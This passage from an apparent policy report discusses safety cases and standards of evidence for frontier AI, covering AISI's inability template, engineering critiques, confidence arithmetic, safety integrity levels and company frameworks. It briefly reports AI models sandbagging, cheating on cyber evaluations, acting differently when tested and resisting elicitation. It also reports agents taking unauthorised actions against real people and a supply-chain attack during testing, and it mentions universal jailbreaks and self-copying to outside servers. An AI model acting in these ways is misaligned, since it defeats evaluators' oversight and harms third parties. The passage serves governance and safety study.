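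The developer then reasons from the evidence to the claim. A score of 12% means that the model cannot do the puzzles at apprentice level, so it cannot raise an untrained attacker to that level. If the other scenarios give the same result, the developer concludes that the model poses no unacceptable risk from known kinds of attack. The template treats each step as true once the evidence is in. Barrett and colleagues object that a decision-maker still has to ask how confident to be in the claim, and Goemans and colleagues themselves suggest attaching probabilities in later work.

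The template also includes two assumptions with no supporting evidence. One is that the developer has thought of every relevant feature of the proxy tasks. The other is that a test can seriously understate a model's ability only if the testers make too little effort or the model deliberately underperforms. If either assumption is wrong, the case can fail even though every test was done properly.

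### When the model has the capability

AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a summary published in November 2024, explains that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. For example, the threshold might be 40%, the share of puzzles that apprentices solve. If a model solves 12%, the conclusion that it lacks the capability would be wrong only if the testing was very poor. At 36%, a slightly better prompt could overturn that conclusion, even with equally thorough testing. At 45%, the claim is false, and more testing cannot change that.

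The developer must then make a different argument, usually that safeguards will stop people from misusing the model. It must still show that the model is unable to do serious harm of its own accord. For even more capable systems, AISI expects to need safety cases that account for the possibility that a model hides its abilities or works against its safeguards.

Evidence that safeguards work is harder to get than evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Testers can measure what one model can do under conditions they control, but a claim about safeguards covers everyone who might attack them after release, including people using methods that do not exist yet. Much of the evidence consists of failed attacks by a red team, and AISI said in its 2024 programme that such evidence needs its own supporting argument, for instance that the red team was skilled and had good reason to try hard.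 In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards on almost any request) against the best-defended systems. A safety case based on a red team that had never tried the technique would then have lost much of its support.

The 2024 template probably no longer helps the leading developers with hacking risks. In spring 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. OpenAI would struggle to argue that the model is too weak to matter, although the simulation did not directly test how much it helps an untrained person.

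The tests have become harder to trust as well. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of deliberately underperforming. In July 2026, AISI found cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Unlike underperformance, cheating would normally raise a score, but it also means the score may not measure what the testers think it does.

The template also assumes that testing is safe. During a routine AISI cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why the model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which a target is attacked through software it relies on. A developer might now need some assurance about a model before it can safely collect the evidence for a safety case.

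### Safe enough, and in whose view

After the hacking template, AISI published a sketch of a safety case based on control in January 2025. In May it published another based on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help humans supervise them. An example case for safeguards against misuse, by Clymer and colleagues, followed in June. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a February 2025 overview, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that full and correct safety cases were still impossible. They did not know how to word the top-level claim or how to quantify confidence in the arguments. As of late November 2026, that overview was the last post visibly filed under "Safety Cases" on AISI's blog. The institute has kept publishing research that a safety case would need, such as tests of safeguards and monitoring, so it may have stopped using the heading but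 continued the work.

Neither the 2024 programme, the template nor the 2025 overview states how strong a safety case must be. In November 2024, AISI pointed instead to an agreement governments had made in Seoul to develop risk thresholds together. That work was still under way at the time.

Buhl and colleagues, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2024, use "safe enough" to mean that the system "does not pose unacceptable risk", which leaves "unacceptable" to be defined. They describe defining it with a numerical limit, a comparison (such as the common requirement that a self-driving car be at least as safe as a human driver), or a capability threshold used as a proxy for risk. Other industries often divide risk into three zones: too high to allow, low enough to ignore, and a middle zone where the operator must do everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. Buhl and colleagues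 expect early AI safety cases to settle for a broad qualitative statement.

Judging a system's safety by comparison avoids having to set an absolute number. But a general-purpose model has no human counterpart, so a developer would probably compare it with models already on the market. If each release only has to be about as safe as the last one, the standard can fall a little each time.

In their sketch of a case, approval also expires. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for further training that uses more than 10% of the original computing effort. Once the model has improved beyond that allowance, the developer must write a new case. This is sensible for a product that changes after release, though it depends on forecasting how quickly users will find new abilities.

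Inside a company, senior management decides on a safety case after a team separate from its writers has reviewed it. Under regulation, an official body would normally set the objective and might also review the case and decide on it. If the developer chooses its own objective, Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to examine that choice too. They would also like outsiders to take part, for example by arguing in a "risk case" that the system is dangerous.

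The main argument for preferring safety cases to detailed rules for frontier AI is that rules go out of date and developers know more about their own systems than regulators do. But detailed rules are usually public, so outsiders can check whether a company has followed them. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and accepting it depends on the reviewer's judgement, which leaves room for favouritism. Experience elsewhere suggests that weak reviewers miss errors and confirmation bias.

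Buhl and colleagues list the lack of an agreed standard for an adequate safety case as an unsolved problem, and expect experts to disagree more as systems become more capable. They advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust. They would also hold back sufficiently advanced systems that lack an adequate case, so those systems would have to wait for the methods to improve. Developers have not waited to adopt safety cases, and by November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described them as part of the company's process.

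### Objections from safety engineering

Some engineers who write safety cases question how AI researchers use the term. In a 2026 critique, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York point out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That justification no longer holds if the researchers drop the methods those industries use.

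The main complaint is that most of the AI work concentrates on the decision to deploy, whereas in established practice the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. In effect, an AI developer calls its system safe because tests at the end found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test engines against bird strikes, but an engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the tests are only one part of the argument. An AI developer working this way would record, for example, what it removed from the training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, and why it thought that was enough.

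The complaint has most force when a model is dangerous and the developer has to argue that it will behave, because decisions made in training are then some of the best evidence available. If the developer can instead argue that the model is unable to do harm, such as by planning a cyberattack, it hardly matters how the model was trained. Feakins and colleagues also think that organisational culture matters more for highly capable systems, and criticise earlier AISI work for implying that arguments about culture suit only weaker ones. In October 2026 AISI itself wrote that risks were now appearing earlier, during development, which supports their view.

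The criticism of the hacking template is about notation, but it reflects a real weakness. The template supports its claim about new kinds of attack with evidence of monitoring and emergency plans, but gives no argument linking that evidence to the claim. Monitoring may show that the developer would notice a new attack, but the template would also need to explain why the developer would notice soon enough to keep the risk acceptably low.

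Feakins and colleagues also reject the idea of reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. They write that authorities including the Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and turned them down, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but paying someone to attack the developer's safety argument still looks worthwhile for frontier AI, where reviewers may know much less than the developer.

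To decide how much evidence is enough, Feakins and colleagues use a principle from British safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The organisation responsible keeps reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth, and a named risk owner then decides whether to accept what remains. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite. They think the principle eases this problem, but it is hard to see how, because if the possible loss is infinite, no precaution is ever too expensive and the developer can never stop reducing the risk. The three zones help, because regulators can allow a risk that is low enough without weighing every further precaution, but someone still has to decide where the zones begin. The risk owner is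 also likely to be the AI company, while most of the harm would fall on other people.

Ibrahim Habli, one of the critics, also led the work behind a broader proposal, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls for a single safety case covering the AI model, the system around it, and the ethical question of who benefits and who bears the risk. It restates a general norm of the field that the more "critical, novel and uncertain" a system and its setting are, the more detailed the safety case's argument and evidence should be.

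Unlike scaling by severity alone, this rule would require more evidence for a new and poorly understood system than for a familiar one that could do the same damage. Frontier models are new, poorly understood and potentially very damaging. But the rule requires more detail, which a company can supply by writing a longer document. Habli and colleagues recognise this danger, citing the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted how safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise on paper. They also admit that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible.

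One of their examples shows what a clear standard looks like. A satellite uses AI to spot wildfires and alert the emergency services.

- It must detect 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area.
- It must locate each fire to within 200 metres.
- The services must hear of a fire within three hours of its start.
- False alarms must not exceed those of the existing service, which average 52 a month.

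A reviewer can check each of these. The designers can give numbers because the system does one task and they know what failure looks like. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such list of failures, so its safety argument has to cover everything that users might do with the model.

### Acting before the evidence is firm

British industries mostly adopted safety cases after fatal or near-fatal accidents had shown that the hazards were real. Habli and colleagues trace the first ones, in the nuclear industry in 1965, to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after 72 people died in the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

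Governments have to make decisions about AI without firm evidence of its risks. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma" in its January 2025 edition. AI can advance quickly while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may impose useless or unnecessary measures, and one that waits for firm evidence may act too late to prevent harm.

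Requiring developers to make a safety case settles who loses when evidence about a particular model is missing. The dilemma is about policy, though, and a government must still decide whether to impose that requirement while experts disagree about the danger. AISI faced a small version of this choice in 2024, when some people argued that work on safety cases could wait because AI progress might stall before severe risks appeared. It replied that under such uncertainty one should prepare for both possibilities. That is persuasive for a research programme, which wastes little if it proves unnecessary, but less so for a rule that could keep useful products off the market for years.

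To soften the dilemma, Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases, with no power to block a release, and gain enforcement powers only if evidence of serious risk emerges. Officials would learn to read safety cases, and the burden on developers would be modest. The plan works if the warning comes well before the disaster and the legislature acts on it quickly. With capabilities rising as fast as they did in 2026, it would be safer to write the enforcement powers into the first law and have them take effect when a stated trigger is met.

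### Who can turn a case down

In the nuclear industry, a regulator has to approve the safety case before it grants a licence. Britain has no such requirement for frontier AI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. If a developer sent it a poor safety case, AISI could explain what was wrong, but the developer could still release the model.

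AISI's access to models is uncertain. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, this followed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Without assured access, AISI can hardly insist on better evidence. It also says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements, and that it hopes to develop good practice with industry that could later inform formal standards.

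American guidance is voluntary too. In January 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, issued a second draft of NIST AI 800-1, its guidelines on misuse of powerful models. The draft recommends safeguards in proportion to the risk of misuse, but it leaves developers to decide how strong the proof must be that the safeguards work, and NIST does not approve or reject the result.

In October 2026 NIST's AI centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should start or resume training runs, evaluations and deployments only if senior leadership "is satisfied with the risk levels". This covers the stages before release that Feakins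 and colleagues say safety cases neglect. But the recommendation doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, and it leaves the judgement to the company's own leaders. The agencies also recommend working with independent auditors, who can advise those leaders but not overrule them.

In November 2026, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's approach in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). These include the lack of a definition of acceptable risk, statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop. The committee can only make recommendations, so filling any of these gaps would require a government decision and, for the new powers, an Act of Parliament.

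## What a numerical standard of evidence would require

The 2023 pause letter asked for confidence that grows with the stakes but gave no figure, and AISI's template for cyber misuse deliberately did not quantify "unacceptable" risk. A regulator who wanted numbers would need to know how much confidence to require before approving a model and how much testing would support that confidence. Both can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but for frontier AI, people dispute the inputs to the first calculation, and few existing tests meet the conditions for the second.

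### The required confidence

Suppose an official must approve or refuse a model. If the model is safe, approving it brings society a gain, B. If it is unsafe, approving it causes a loss, L. Refusing it brings neither. If the official thinks the model is safe with probability p, approval is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, and the official should approve only if that is more than zero. Rearranging gives the condition:

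p > L / (L + B)

The required confidence depends only on the size of the loss relative to the gain.

- If L = B, it is 1/2, or 50%. The official only has to think the model more likely safe than not.
- If L = 99B, it is 99/100, or 99%.
- If L = 9,999B, it is 9,999/10,000, or 99.99%.

When the loss is much larger than the gain, the doubt an official can accept is roughly the gain divided by the loss (B/L), so a loss ten times as large reduces the acceptable doubt to about a tenth. This is probably the most natural reading of the pause letter's sliding scale. If the gain also grows tenfold, the required confidence stays the same.

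The Dutch nuclear rule is stricter than the formula because it cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. Koessler and colleagues attribute the difference to an aversion to large accidents. An official could get the same result from the formula by treating an accident with ten times the deaths as a hundred times as bad.

The formula treats a model as either safe or unsafe, with one size of gain and one size of loss. An unsafe model might cause a large disaster, a small one or none, so L has to be an average over these outcomes. If an unsafe model had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster and otherwise did no harm, L would be a hundredth of the loss from that disaster. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, the required confidence is 100%, which no model can reach.

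The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose three more months of tests would mean giving up a tenth of B but would settle the question for certain. Approving now keeps that tenth but risks L, so it is the better choice only if (1 − p)L is less than 0.1B. With L = 99B, the required confidence rises from 99% to about 99.9%. Real tests never settle the question completely, so the right figure would lie between the two.

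### Disputes over the loss and the gain

Two officials may both be 99.5% sure that a model is safe. If one thinks L is 99 times B and the other thinks it is 9,999 times B, the first should approve the model and the second should refuse it. Further tests of the model may not settle their disagreement, which is about how bad a disaster would be and how much the model is worth.

The gain is hard to estimate because it is spread so widely. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, convened to work towards a common standard. According to the paper, advanced AI will probably contribute to medical breakthroughs, but nobody can easily predict how likely a particular system is to help cure cancer. It is also unclear how to compare a rise in GDP with the deaths from a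 terrorist attack. The benefit test in the FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill, faces the same difficulty.

Caputo and colleagues would therefore focus on harm until people can measure benefits better. That is practical, but a regulator who sets a limit on harm still makes an unstated judgement about benefits. Koessler and colleagues would have the regulator count the benefits when it sets the limit, so that larger benefits justify a looser limit. They describe how maritime regulators did this with a ratio of benefits to deaths borrowed from aviation, measuring benefits by company revenue. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of fundamental scientific advances.

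Caputo and colleagues think the severity of losing control of an AI system is also hard to estimate, because the possible outcomes vary so much. Regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable even where they have decades of accident data. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

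The required confidence also depends on whose loss and gain one counts. If society's loss would be 99 times its gain, the required confidence is 99%. A company that would collect a tenth of the gain but bear only a hundredth of the loss would need about 91% confidence to go ahead, because its own loss would be 9.9 times its gain. An honest company could therefore release a model that the public should want held back.

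*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 paper from the same Oxford initiative, considers cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty. It mentions an alternative from climate planning called robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many plausible futures. This method remains largely untested for frontier AI. Officials could apply the idea by working backwards from the required confidence level. At 99.5% confidence, a model passes as long as L is less than 199 times B. Officials then only have to decide whether the loss could plausibly be larger than that, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

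### How many clean trials

Suppose a developer claims that a safeguard fails at most once in a million uses, and the official wants 95% confidence in the claim. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of getting n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The official looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. At any higher true rate, a record with no failures would have been less than 5% likely, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

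With 300 trials and no failures, a developer can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. A claim of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one trial fails, the 1 in a million claim takes about 4.7 million.

Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials than tightening the risk limit. The bound is about 4.6/n at 99% confidence and about 9.2/n at 99.99%, so moving from 95% to 99.99% confidence only triples the number of trials. Making the risk limit a thousand times stricter multiplies the number of trials by a thousand.

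In the earlier example of three models under a fixed limit, model B's safeguards could fail at most once in 10,000 attempts and model C's at most once in 100,000. Their developers would need 30,000 and 300,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt took a skilled tester an hour, that would be about 17 and 170 years of full-time work for one person. Automated attacks take far less of testers' time, but they cover only methods that someone has thought to automate.

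Other industries cannot show by testing alone that they meet their limits either. To show a failure rate of 1 in a billion per flight-hour, the US aviation limit, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight-hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flight for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore also rely on their understanding of the design, and nobody yet understands a large AI model well enough to do the same.

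### Why AI tests are not trials of this kind

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are independent of one another and representative of real use, and most tests of frontier models meet neither condition.

Caputo and colleagues point out that a capability evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Suppose testers use one poor prompt on 1,000 hacking puzzles, and the model fails them all. The failures share a cause, so they are closer to one trial than to a thousand. A better prompt might reverse many of the results at once.

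Test conditions also differ from later use. Caputo and colleagues note that users can extend a model's abilities after its release with scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks) or by letting it reason for longer. A model that was harmless when tested could therefore become dangerous without any change to the model itself. The threat also depends on who is trying to misuse the model.

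Attackers also adapt. They keep looking for a way past the safeguards, then repeat whatever works and may share it. A million ordinary requests might not include the one wording that gets through. Once somebody publishes that wording, the safeguard might fail almost every time against people who use it, even if its failure rate was one in a million the day before. Caputo and colleagues therefore list the discovery of a new jailbreaking technique as a reason to reassess a model already on the market. Red-teaming is better at showing how much effort a skilled attacker needs than at estimating a failure rate.

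Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them, as the *Science* paper warned in 2024. If a model can tell a test from real use, 3 million trials without a failure would not establish a limit on how often it fails in real use. More tests of the same kind would not help, so the developer would need other evidence, such as monitoring of real use or an understanding of what happens inside the model.

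The rule still works for ordinary errors. A developer who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous medical advice to people with no bad intentions can count the cases in a random sample of real conversations. The rule works worst for deliberate attacks and loss of control, but these are the risks for which people mostly want evidence to scale with severity.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers in other fields have dealt with the limits of testing by requiring better methods as well as lower failure rates. IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard, covers electrical and electronic safety systems, such as the automatic shut-off on a chemical tank. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the level a system needs depends on how much it must reduce a risk.

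Suppose a tank without a shut-off would reach a dangerous pressure once every 10 years, and the operator may tolerate an accident only once in 20,000 years. The shut-off must cut the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, a failure rate that falls within level 3.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Clean trials needed to reach the level, at 95% confidence | Formal methods for specifying the software |
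|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | No recommendation |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | Recommended |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Recommended |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Highly recommended |

(For systems that run continuously, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour, and level 4 means between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million.)

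Formal methods describe mathematically what the software must do, so that engineers can prove properties of it. The standard also requires safety assessors to be more independent at higher levels. An independent person can assess the system at level 1, but level 4 requires an independent organisation.

The required methods matter because the failure probabilities mainly suit hardware. A valve sticks at random, and engineers have records of how often valves stick. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear. The standard therefore requires methods that should prevent or catch such mistakes, with stricter methods at higher levels. The link between the methods and the probabilities rests largely on engineering judgement. Barrett and colleagues call this an indirect way of supporting a probability, since the developer shows that it followed the standard and the number comes from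 the standard.

A regulator could assign a level to an AI safeguard with a well-defined job, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens. Model B's safeguards would have to reach level 4, the highest level, and model C's would have to reach the strictest end of it. However, nobody has methods for large neural networks that are as reliable as formal specification is for a shut-off valve, and an AI safeguard, unlike the valve on a chemical tank, may face deliberate attempts to get around it. An AI standard could still copy the structure, in which higher levels require lower failure rates, stricter methods and more independent assessors.

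### Putting a number on a cyber safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence a real argument deserves. They took part of AISI's template for arguing that a model cannot add to cyber risk and expanded it with invented details. They then applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and challenging safety cases. In this method, the developer first builds an argument in which every step follows logically from the claims and evidence beneath it. Reviewers look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt any part of the argument. Someone then decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

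The part they studied concerns new kinds of cyberattack. Its main claim is that the company would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would revise the safety case within five more, and the company would withdraw the model within another day. Each of these claims relies on a piece of evidence and on an assumption about that evidence, for instance that a successful drill is representative of a real emergency. The argument also assumes that no time passes between the steps, so it has seven parts in all, three pieces of evidence and four assumptions.

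The developer gives each part a probability, and in Assurance 2.0 it also has to ask how much the evidence changed that probability. If a reviewer was 98% sure of a claim before a test and 98.5% sure afterwards, the high figure mostly reflects the reviewer's earlier opinion. A second piece of evidence adds most when it comes from a different kind of source. For example, a company might watch criminals' chat groups and also collect reports from other firms' security teams.

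Barrett and colleagues combined the probabilities in two ways. The product method multiplies them. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts about all the parts and subtracts the total from 100%. For illustration, they gave the three pieces of evidence probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to about 43%. Once they included the four assumptions, the product fell to about 20%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the sum-of-doubts method gave a confidence of zero.

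They list independence between the parts as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplication needs it. Adding the doubts works however the parts are related, because the chance that at least one part is wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Multiplying as if the parts were independent may be too pessimistic here, because a well-funded and competent company would probably do all three jobs well.

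The figures become harder to meet at the confidence levels that grave harms call for. For 95% confidence in the whole, each of the seven parts needs about 99.3%. If L is 9,999 times B and the official wants 99.99%, the doubt about each part can be no more than about 1 in 70,000. One part depends on whether managers would switch off a profitable product in an emergency. Nobody could honestly be that sure of it, and this is a small piece of a much larger safety case.

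A more thorough argument can also score lower, because every uncertain claim it adds lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the figure by hand to compensate, but that brings back the subjective judgement the calculation was meant to constrain.

### Fifty copies of a language model

Barrett and colleagues estimated the probabilities for the individual parts with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. They had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates was below 10 percentage points. In calculating the final figure, the researchers gave more weight to the copies whose answers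 changed least between rounds.

To check the panel, the researchers gave it 100 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's own forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. This is encouraging, but a forecaster can be well calibrated just by staying near the average, and the panel did give less extreme answers.

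The panel then assessed eight doubts about AISI's template. It gave seven a 62% to 73% chance of being justified, including 67% for the worry that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. The eighth, that a model might scheme and resist the training testers use to bring out its abilities, got 19%. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, which helps an outside reviewer check the work. But 50 copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to make these assessments for now, perhaps with help from AI.

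They conclude that nobody should trust the final figure as an absolute measure of confidence. For a completed version of the cyber case, they think the figure could easily drop to zero. They would use the numbers for comparisons, such as deciding which doubt to investigate first. In their example, ruling out the possibility that monitoring would miss an attack for weeks raises overall confidence by 8 percentage points. Ruling out the possibility that managers would ignore the shutdown procedure adds only 3 and takes more effort, so the team should start with the monitoring.

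Barrett and colleagues think a detailed shared understanding between developer and regulator is a more realistic goal for decision-making than a trusted probability. They would show executives the quality of the evidence and argument, and the degree of scientific agreement, alongside any number. They still recommend assessing confidence formally as capabilities rise, because trying to estimate it leads to better safety cases.

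Dangers nobody has thought of remain an unresolved problem. The template relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack, but there will always be some doubt about whether monitoring can detect them. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from that doubt, which means estimating the harm from attacks that are unknown by definition. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, so that society could withstand an attack nobody foresaw.

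### Numbers where they work

Koessler et al. and Caputo et al. both see a role for numerical risk limits but would not rely on numbers alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* recommends no solution of its own.

Koessler and colleagues would treat a numerical limit as one consideration among several until risk estimates improve, so exceeding it would not automatically block a release. They also see an advantage in measuring different dangers in the same units. A company that measures both cyber and biological risks in expected deaths can hold them to the same standard, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow far more risk in one area than in the other.

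They suggest dividing the work among several experts to make it harder for a company to produce the estimate it wants. One expert would estimate how much a model helps someone think of a biological weapon, another how much it helps them acquire the materials, and others would cover the later stages, up to the weapon's release. This limits any one expert's influence on the total, but the company still chooses the experts unless the rule gives that choice to someone else.

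Caputo and colleagues propose risk tiers, categories of expected harm with safeguards attached to each. They would define the tiers with numbers wherever modelling is good enough, and they think cybersecurity is a promising place to start because it has established methods and systems for reporting incidents. They also expect minor AI-enabled attacks to come before major ones, because weak systems are easier to break into, and the minor attacks would give forecasters data before the major ones occur. That expectation is reasonable if capabilities rise gradually, but a large jump between two models could leave little time to learn from the small attacks.

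Where nobody can produce useful numbers, Caputo and colleagues would describe scenarios instead. The top tier might be a complete disaster of a specified kind, and the lower tiers partial versions of it. For loss of control, a lower tier might be a model that copies itself to an outside server and stays there until its developer finds it. If nobody can write useful scenarios either, they would use capability thresholds.

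They also want wider safety buffers in the higher tiers, and "higher burdens of proof" (in legal terms, a higher standard of proof) for any developer who wants to shrink one. This is a fairly precise way to scale evidence to severity. A developer could argue that its measurements are accurate enough to justify a smaller buffer, but it would need better proof for a model that might cause mass casualties than for one that might cause moderate financial losses.

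*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes methods that researchers have since developed for quantifying AI risk. In one, they split an attack into steps, estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, use test scores to estimate how much a model would help, and combine the results. Researchers have applied this method to nine cyber risks. But some dangers, such as loss of control, have no relevant historical record to start from. The paper also points out that companies mostly judge each risk separately, and it treats it as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

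In the same paper, the Oxford group notes that companies' frameworks often lack the safety margins that the EU's code of practice requires.

### False precision

The main objection to numbers is that they look more exact than the knowledge behind them. Suppose a company estimates the yearly chance of a biological disaster at 1 in 40,000 and of a cyber disaster at 1 in 25,000, and an official directs more money to cyber defence as a result. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, they give almost no reason to think the cyber risk is greater, but the official may never learn that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of this false sense of precision, especially when people compare risks in different fields or divide resources between them.

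People with experience of safety cases tend to share the suspicion. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed numerical methods for assessing confidence negatively and only one positively. An earlier review had found that some of these methods could produce implausible results, and that their proponents usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them properly. Non-specialists may also find a precise-looking figure harder to question than a vague claim.

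Proponents of numerical standards reply that terms such as "low risk" and "high confidence" are as uncertain as numerical estimates, and that their uncertainty is harder to see. One reader may take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, so they can sign the same document without noticing that they disagree. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. A company that approves a model that could be used to cause a catastrophe has in effect decided that the benefits outweigh the harm, given how likely the harm is. Stating these judgements as numbers lets other people challenge them.

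The reply is convincing as long as the number does not become an automatic pass mark. An estimate can come with a range, and if the range is wide, the official has reason to ask for better evidence or a larger margin. The official can also use arithmetic to check whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose a developer says its safeguards fail once in a million attempts, and its evidence is 500 failed attacks by a red team. Even on generous assumptions, that evidence could support a failure rate of about 1 in 170 at best. The official can see that the developer hasn't proved its claim, even without knowing the true failure rate.

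## Company frameworks and the Seoul commitments: stricter evidence at higher capability

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to decide in advance how much risk from their models would be too much. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu among them, and the UK government had added more names by February 2025. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does about the results.

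Every framework must set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A company may continue developing and deploying a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

The commitments do not specify how confident a company must be that a model's risk is below the threshold. If a company's experts think it 60% likely that the remaining risk from a new model is below it, the company can conclude that the threshold is met and go ahead. There would still be a 40% chance that the risk is at a level the company itself has called intolerable.

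The requirement for a positive assessment at least puts the burden of proof on the company. The stricter-sounding promise not to develop the model at all is weaker in this respect, because it applies only when mitigations "cannot be applied". It does not bind a company that is merely unsure whether its mitigations work.

Companies also choose their own thresholds. They should do so with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but they do not need anyone's approval. They should also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks. A threshold can refer to capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the way people will use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached it. That condition favours capability thresholds, which are much easier to check than estimates of risk.

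Governments could also have set limits. At the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Yoshua Bengio said the voluntary commitments would need regulation alongside them, as reported in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic published its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, eight months before the Seoul summit and has rewritten it several times since. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Staff and outside evaluators test what each model can do and how it tends to behave, and Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the results every three to six months. The policy has four capability thresholds, and at each one a developer should make a "strong argument" for safety.

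- If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- If it can replace the scarce experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind, the argument must cover well-funded teams too.
- If people rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage, the argument is that the systems will not do so in a way that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.
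- If it can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, the argument must cover attackers backed by leading states, the developer's own staff up to the chief executive, and the model itself.

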